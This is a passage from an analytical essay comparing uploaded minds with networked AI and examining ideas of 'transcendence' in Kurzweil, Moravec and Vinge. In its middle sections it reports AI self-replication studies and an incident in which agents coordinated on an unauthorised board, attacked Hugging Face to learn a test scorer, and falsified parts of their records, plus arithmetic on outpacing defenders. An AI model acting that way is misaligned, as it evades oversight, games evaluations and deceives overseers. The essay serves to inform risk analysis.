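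He considers whether the internet could become a "virtual skull" for a unified intellect. He thinks a web-based system could conceivably have everything it needs, including ample computing power, except for one crucial ingredient, and then "blaze up with superintelligence" when that ingredient arrives. If the ingredient is a better program, this is a hardware overhang. The AI would run on the network, but its intelligence would come from whoever wrote the program.

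### Where a mind comes from and where it runs

"Upload" describes a mind's origin, while "networked AI" describes where it runs or acts.

| | Upload | Networked AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A scan of one person's brain | Usually training or programming, but it could be an upload |
| Similarity to a human | Starts with the donor's memories, abilities and motives | Depends on how people made it |
| Number of minds | One, until somebody copies it | One, many or unclear |
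| Main advantage | A person's full range of skills, in a form that people can copy and speed up | Access to many machines, accounts and sources of data |
| What it needs to run | Perhaps 20,000 AI chips of 2026 | Anything from one chip to many data centres, plus connections |

Zanichelli and colleagues don't list a wide network among the capabilities necessary for emulation. An uploaded contract lawyer could run in a locked building with no outside connection. If her employer gave her an email account, she could act remotely, and if it opened branches in fifty cities, it could run a copy of her in each.

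A designed AI can also be confined to one machine. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model from Alibaba, runs on a single high-end graphics processor, so its owner could keep it on a computer disconnected from the network.

Uploads would be much worse at spreading, though, because of their size. The LessWrong memo estimates that storing the synapses alone would take about 3.4 million gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take a month, compared with 43 seconds for a model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each. The upload would then need thousands of chips at its destination, where the small model needs one, so it probably couldn't copy itself onto someone's server unnoticed.

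### How far one mind can stretch

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. Brain simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the signal covers 20 kilometres in that time. If an emulation runs at human speed and all its parts have to exchange data with each other at each step, its computers must all be within 20 kilometres of each other. In practice they must be closer, because calculation takes up part of each step.

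Having to synchronise at every step would rule out a mind that covered the world. A signal takes 28 milliseconds to travel the roughly 5,600 kilometres between New York and London. An emulation split between the two cities and synchronised this way would run at 1/280 of human speed, so four hours of thought would take about 47 days.

Real brains have delays too, however, and engineers could hide the network's delay inside them. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) gives a range from less than 0.1 milliseconds between close neurons to more than 10 milliseconds between distant ones. If a signal isn't due at its destination for 10 milliseconds, the computers have nearly that long to deliver it. Simulators already use this trick. According to a companion paper with the same main title, machines exchange signals once per minimum delay, sending everything that has accumulated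 since the last exchange. If the only connections between two sites are slow ones, the sites can be much further apart:

| Shortest natural delay between the sites | At human speed | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 20 km | 4 km | 20 m |
| 1 millisecond | 200 km | 40 km | 200 m |
| 10 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 400 km | 2 km |

These are upper limits because they assume that calculation takes no time. To get near the bottom row, engineers would have to divide the brain so that no fast connection crossed the gap. The obvious place to divide it is between the two hemispheres. If some connections there were too fast, engineers could slow them and test whether the upload noticed, or run the whole mind more slowly.

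The amount of data wouldn't prevent this division. Around 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. If each carries three signals a second and each signal takes 8 bytes to describe, the total is about 38 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of one modern fibre-optic line.

Dividing a brain among thousands of computers is harder, because each neuron sends tiny messages to thousands of others in no regular pattern. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies communication between machines as the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for about 100 trillion synapses, and communication is still the central difficulty even though its 18,432 computing nodes all belong to one supercomputer. Spreading those nodes across a continent would make the problem far worse.

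A designed AI might tolerate distance better than an uploaded mind, since it doesn't have to run as fast as a brain. How far apart a mind's parts can be depends on how often they need to communicate. A language model, for example, produces text in short pieces, passing each through a series of layers. If the first half of the layers were in New York and the second half in London, each piece would require one round trip of 56 milliseconds. That allows about 18 pieces a second, which is faster than most people read. But if each of a hundred layers were split between the two cities, and its halves had to exchange data once, a single piece would take at least 2.8 seconds.

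Separate copies avoid the problem because each keeps its own parts close together and sends the others only messages, which can arrive late without disrupting any copy's thinking. Even between opposite sides of the world, the delay is only about 100 milliseconds, which a copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience as 100 seconds.

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to exchange far more data than speech can carry. It might then be unclear how many minds there were. Fast minds could share thoughts this closely within a building, but between continents they would have to communicate more like people writing letters.

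### From access to more copies

In the usual argument for abrupt change, an AI gains access to other computers and uses them to obtain money and computing power. It spends these on more copies or better minds, which then transform the world. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

AI models have become much better at the early steps of self-replication. UK AISI tests the component skills on simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

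A real attempt would need all of these skills in sequence. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it would complete them 66 percent of the time, so moderate gains at each stage can produce a large gain overall. The AI would also have to avoid detection throughout, which UK AISI judged the models of 2025 unlikely to do. UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed every component test could necessarily replicate itself.

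In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported a more complete demonstration, in which a small model spread through computers in four countries in under three hours after a single instruction (Min 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). But the researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable and told the models which ones to attack. The experiment tested whether the models could copy an AI, not whether they would choose to.

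Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in these tests, succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. Its files aren't public, so the researchers had it install one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of a copy of itself. An intelligence explosion requires each generation to be more capable than the last, but the Qwen model was a less successful attacker than Opus.

Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how quickly copies would multiply if attacks went equally well everywhere and targets never ran out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a result of 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. The number of copies would double roughly every 53 minutes. At that rate there would be 40 million after about 22 hours, which matches the memo's forecast for the number of AI chips in the world at the end of 2026. Other powerful graphics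 cards exist, but even with ten times as many machines, growth would stop only about three hours later, when every machine had a copy.

Defenders could stop it much earlier. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the condition for survival as an inequality: copies must appear faster than people take them down. Applied to Palisade's upper limit, and treating the growth as smooth, the average life of a copy makes a huge difference:

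| Average time before defenders remove a copy | Expected copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|
| Never removed | 13,000 |
| One day | About 7,900 |
| Two hours | About 32 |
| One hour | Fewer than one |

The threshold is about 76 minutes. Defenders rarely find intruders that quickly by hand, but they could also use AI, and they could slow the spread by fixing the weaknesses it depends on. An AI that tried to hide would probably have to copy itself more slowly. It could also rent machines legally, which would give defenders less reason to notice it, but it would need an income.

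Renting machines doesn't take much intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers on a commercial market and create more agents, guided only by economic settings that each agent inherits from its parent. The agents ran against replicas of the payment network and the server market, not the live ones.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies they considered on that question pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication. Their review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't reflect the improvements since. They also point out that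 responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, so better evidence might come only from accidents.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

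The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments that would give the others useful information. This is a mild version of the self-sacrifice Shulman expected from copies of one upload, though these agents came from several models and nobody had selected them for loyalty.

The incident is strong evidence that many copies can do things that one can't, but much weaker evidence for a network mind. There were about 58 messages and files per agent over roughly five days, whereas the two halves of a brain exchange hundreds of millions of signals every second. The agents were more like a poorly supervised group of workers than a single mind. They also worked together on a narrow set of problems, so they weren't close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

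The group also did not grow by reproducing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the board gained members as existing agents discovered it and OpenAI started new ones. Activity fell when many of the agents' runs ended. Such a group can be dangerous, but because it depends on someone else's experiment for computing power, it can't keep growing once the experiment stops.

Detection was difficult even though OpenAI owned the computers and kept records of what the agents did. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Someone trying to trace copies across thousands of unrelated companies would have far worse records.

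### More copies or better minds

If an AI got past the defenders and ran a million copies of itself, each copy would still be only as intelligent as the original. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks in better ways. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. A thousand copies of that mind probably wouldn't do much better in one year.

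More copies help with problems that the AI can occasionally solve. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of finding an answer, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly find it. But copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances aren't independent. Extra copies don't help if the problem is beyond what the AI can do.

Reach matters more if the AI is good enough to do AI research. In Shulman's model of emulated researchers, extra machines speed up every improvement, but they make acceleration more likely only if the number of machines keeps growing along with the researchers' efficiency. A networked AI might meet this condition for a while, because a better AI could earn access to more machines or break into them, until the machines ran out or their owners took them back.

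Scattered machines are also poorly suited to making better AI. During training, computers have to keep combining their updates to the model. If they were in ordinary offices with connections of 100 megabits a second, sending one complete copy of a 27-billion-parameter model would take 72 minutes. They could send updates less often or compress them, but a single large data centre would still work much better. A data centre would also be much harder for an AI to take over unnoticed. An intelligence explosion therefore seems more likely to start with an AI company giving its own model a data centre to work with than with an AI that has escaped onto thousands of strangers' computers.

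### Effects in the world

An AI of fixed intelligence could still be dangerous. In January 2003, a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer, which had no intelligence, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. Copies of a human-level AI could do much more damage because they could adapt to each system and deceive the people running it. They could also start doing useful work just as suddenly if a company released them to its customers on a single day.

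According to a 2025 paper mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the ability to copy itself is not enough to make an AI dangerous, and its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. The same factors would limit an upload. For example, an uploaded lawyer with no accounts or clients would have little effect on the world, however many machines her copies ran on.

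Physical action is slower for both. A networked AI can order parts, hire people and operate any machine connected to the network, in many countries at once. An upload confined to a laboratory could not, but it could do the same once its owner allowed it online. Neither could make concrete set faster or shorten the months it takes to manufacture a chip. A million copies could start a million projects on the same day, but they would compete for the same factories, ships and electricians.

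## What counts as transcendence

A million copies of an AI competing for electricians might change the world, but few people would call that transcendence. Books about where uploading and superhuman AI could lead often use the word, though. Examples include *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*.

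*Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) quotes Kurzweil's explanation that to transcend simply means "to go beyond". This definition does not specify what a mind has to go beyond. Writers on the subject use at least five thresholds, and a mind could cross one without coming near the others.

### Leaving the body

By the simplest criterion, a mind transcends biology when none of its thinking depends on living tissue. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book *Mind Children*, describes an operation that would achieve this. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of her brain and writes a program that models them. She can press a button to let the program take over from that layer, and release it to switch back. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the cells and moves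 on to the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty, her body dies, and the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

Moravec also considers moving a living brain into a robot body. He rejects this because it would leave the brain's intelligence limited and fixed, which he regards as our biggest handicap. So for him, leaving the body is worthwhile only as a first step towards a better mind.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expects people to keep their brains and add machine intelligence to them. He expects the machine part to at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part started at 1 percent of the brain's power and doubled yearly, it would overtake the brain in the seventh year and be about 1,300 times as powerful after seventeen. Because the doubling rate would stay constant, the machine part would never jump above its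 earlier trend. The person would still have a living brain, so by the strict criterion she would never have left biology.

### Surpassing people, or baffling them

For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expects only a glut of technology that people never properly absorb. By this standard, a mind counts as transcendent only if it exceeds every human in every intellectual field. Tests can make a mind seem closer to that level than it is. Vinge thought in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, a person using a computer could already meet the criterion as measured by test scores, without much change to how people lived.

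In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects hardly any gap between the two. He thinks an AI able to pass for a human in a demanding conversation will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and will have to hide this to pass. But an AI that surpassed humans in most fields, though not all, might still need people to design its successor if, for example, it was superb at mathematics but poor at choosing experiments.

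A mind might also transcend us by becoming unintelligible. Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". In the introduction to *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair quotes Vinge's comparison between Mark Twain, who could have predicted television, and a dog, which never could.

This criterion is harder to pin down. A mind is beyond us in Vinge's sense only if we couldn't follow its reasons even with plenty of time and a patient teacher. Moravec imagines people in this position, staring at machines that try to describe their discoveries in baby-talk. Being unpredictable isn't enough, since we can fail to predict a chess champion's moves and still understand that she is trying to win. An upload also wouldn't qualify just because its makers had no idea how its brain worked, since its friends might still understand it as well as they ever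 had.

Whether a mind meets this criterion also depends on who is observing it. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that only unenhanced people would see the change as a rupture in history. In the sequel, he writes that we will enhance our own intelligence quickly enough to adapt. An enhanced person and an unenhanced person could therefore live through the same event and disagree about whether it was incomprehensible, much like Hutter's insiders and outsiders.

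### Merging

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to how it stores and processes information. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and human technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe.

In the 2005 book, billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels extend human thought. The 2024 version puts more emphasis on brain–computer interfaces, which would connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), Kurzweil said this would feel like ordinary thinking, except that people wouldn't have to wait to type things into their phones.

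If that is merging, it is a matter of degree and has already begun with phones. A stricter test would be to disconnect the machine and see whether the person can still function and still recognises her memories as her own. Kurzweil is inconsistent about where the merger begins. He defines the fifth epoch as the joining of people and machines, but also writes that a machine that can imitate a human in conversation will bring us to it. An AI could do that without being connected to anyone's brain.

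Moravec goes much further and expects minds to merge. Copies of one person could combine their memories, labelling each with the body in which it happened. Different people could do the same, choosing which memories to share. Since somebody else would usually have better skills and knowledge than yours, he thinks you would end up remembering mostly other people's experiences. By then, it would be unclear who "you" were, and therefore whether you had transcended humanity. His scenario assumes there is a way to combine separately learned memories, which was also the missing step in Shulman's plan for a workforce of reset copies.

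### Turning matter into mind

The most ambitious criterion is control over matter on a huge scale. Moravec's article ends with a civilisation spreading outward from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind". In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, ordinary matter becomes computronium, his word for matter organised to compute as densely as physics allows.

One could measure progress towards this as the share of the solar system's matter, and later of the galaxy's, used for computing. But the expansion couldn't remain explosive for long, because a civilisation that expands at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After a hundred years it would need another 26 years to double that volume, and after ten thousand years another 2,600. Kurzweil suggests that there may be a way around the speed of light, though he calls this highly speculative. Without one, this would be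 the slowest kind of transcendence, with growth eventually falling far below that of today's economy.

### What uploading has to do with it

Hanson's economic argument makes uploading the cause of the change. Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge don't.

Moravec expects robots to become superintelligent on their own, after several decades of commercial development, and sees uploading as how people keep up. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he calls it a solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines will otherwise overtake us and exclude us from all the interesting developments. His upload has a speed control, and edits itself to put off boredom and enlarge its memory. Moravec can assume these improvements because his surgeon starts with a comprehensive understanding of how the brain is organised. An upload whose makers had copied the brain without that understanding might not know how to make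 such edits.

Kurzweil expects the growth of computing and AI to lead to the merger. Publishers Weekly, in a review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists the transfer of memories and personality to a digital medium among the possibilities the merger would open up. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave brain research a causal role, since he expected scientists to learn the principles of intelligence by studying the brain. But this would require only a general understanding of brains, not a copy of any particular person.

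Uploading isn't among Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The nearest is a very close link between a person and a computer. He thought such links might be an easier route than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human part of the link. The same reasoning could support uploading, but an upload made by porting begins with human-level intelligence, which Vinge's routes are meant to exceed.

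### An uploaded scientist goes online

Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014) does make uploading the cause. Extremists shoot an AI researcher, Will Caster, with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn and his friend Max use electrodes to record his brain activity and upload him to a computer. Evelyn then connects him to the internet. He makes a fortune on the financial markets, and the couple build a vast data centre under a desert town. Two years later he has microscopic machines that heal the sick, repair buildings and link the people they cure to his mind. He also grows a new human body. A computer virus destroys him and shuts down much of the world's electricity and the internet.

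Caster gains three different things in the course of the story, and the film runs them together.

At best, uploading lets Caster survive. The upload should have his memories, his knowledge of computer science and his love for Evelyn. Even this assumes too much, since recording electrical activity would miss most of the brain's wiring. Max worries that if they leave anything out, they won't know what they have made. The program also runs on hardware from an AI that Caster had built, so it isn't clear how much of what follows is due to his uploaded mind.

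The internet gives Caster information, a way to act remotely, and somewhere to go when his enemies attack the building. He can use it to find the extremists and report them to the police. But internet access doesn't explain his fortune, because millions of people can trade online and most don't get rich overnight. He must already be much better at trading than they are.

The rest comes from gains in ability that the film never explains. Nothing in Caster's career would have taught him to cure blindness or build tiny self-organising machines. Speed could explain some of it. If he thought a thousand times as fast as a human, he would have two thousand subjective years to learn in two calendar years. But if half of the research time was normally spent waiting for experiments, he would get only about four years' worth of work done in that period. If waiting took up only 1 percent of the time,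 he would get through about 180 years' worth. Thousands of copies of him might do better still, but the film shows only one Caster, and he never seems to wait for experiments.

In a lecture before the shooting, Caster defines transcendence as the point when a machine's intellect exceeds the combined intellect of everyone who has ever lived. This is an extreme version of surpassing people in ability. By the end of the film he has also left his body, merged with other minds, gained power over matter and become hard for his friends to understand. An audience could easily conclude that all these changes happen together, as soon as a mind is uploaded.

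### Four cases

Outside the film, a system can meet some of the five criteria without meeting the others. The table applies them to an upload running at human speed, a large society of such uploads, a networked AI of human ability, and a superintelligence.

| Criterion | One upload | Society of uploads | Networked AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has left the biological body | Yes | Yes | Never had one | Only if it began as an upload |
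| Exceeds every human in ability | No | Not individually | No | Yes |
| Is unintelligible to humans | No | Its members aren't, but its economy might be | Its motives might be strange | Probably |
| Has merged with machines or other minds | Only by running on a machine | Only if members share memories | Not unless people connect to it | Not necessarily |
| Has mastered matter on a large scale | No | Possibly, after much building | No | Possibly, after much building |

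A single upload transcends biology without causing any discontinuity in the economy. If it cost more to run than its donor's salary, hardly any employer would notice. Kurzweil describes the whole singularity as continuous, writing that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so fast that it looks like a rupture.

A discontinuity can also occur without transcendence. Nuclear weapons put explosives thousands of years ahead of their earlier trend, but they didn't make people more intelligent or free them from their bodies. The networked AI could be another example. If a company released it to every employer on the same day, the supply of skilled labour might jump far above its trend, even though the AI would not surpass or merge with anyone and would have no body to leave.

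Even superintelligence could arrive gradually. An AI that improved a little every month would pass the best human in one field after another, and there might be no month when anyone could say it had transcended us.

### Religious hopes in a forecast

Critics have long suspected that these ideas are grouped together for religious reasons. *Will Technology Help Us Transcend the Human Condition* (The Philosophers' Magazine) observes that transcendence used to be the goal of a spiritual quest, and that people now expect it from technology. The New York Review of Books compares Kurzweil's ideas to Gnostic traditions, in which human souls are condemned to a dark material world, and to myths in which a single event transforms the world and interrupts history. Kenyon Review (2013) argues that the singularity puts the human being in the place of God and is valuable mainly as an expression of our hopes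 and anxieties.

These critics can cite many of Kurzweil's own statements. Cannon has collected passages in which Kurzweil calls for a new religion and predicts that the universe will "wake up". When asked whether God exists, Kurzweil answers, "not yet". Cannon takes the passages as a sign that religion is evolving rather than dying, and isn't trying to discredit Kurzweil.

Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue and Transcendence*, traces the wish to overcome the limits of body and brain to the humanism of the Enlightenment, whereas the critics trace it to religion. But a forecast's origin, religious or secular, doesn't determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked his theory because it resembled the biblical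 creation, but observations settled the matter in his favour.

The criticism is more useful as a warning about where to check a forecaster's work. Someone who hopes to escape death has a motive to believe that the necessary technology will arrive in time, and Kurzweil's predictions are specific enough to test. In his 2024 book he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that "we have kept on schedule". That is very fast progress, but it means that computing power per dollar doubled about every sixteen months, and in 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year. At that rate the gain would have been about 260,000-fold by 2023, about 23 times the actual gain, yet he still expects the singularity in 2045.

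He also predicted in 2005 that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works, but they still can't faithfully emulate a worm. AI has advanced much closer to his schedule, but mostly because companies trained it on enormous amounts of data, not because anyone worked out how the brain works. So far, his predictions about machines surpassing people have held up better than his predictions about the brain science people would need to join them.
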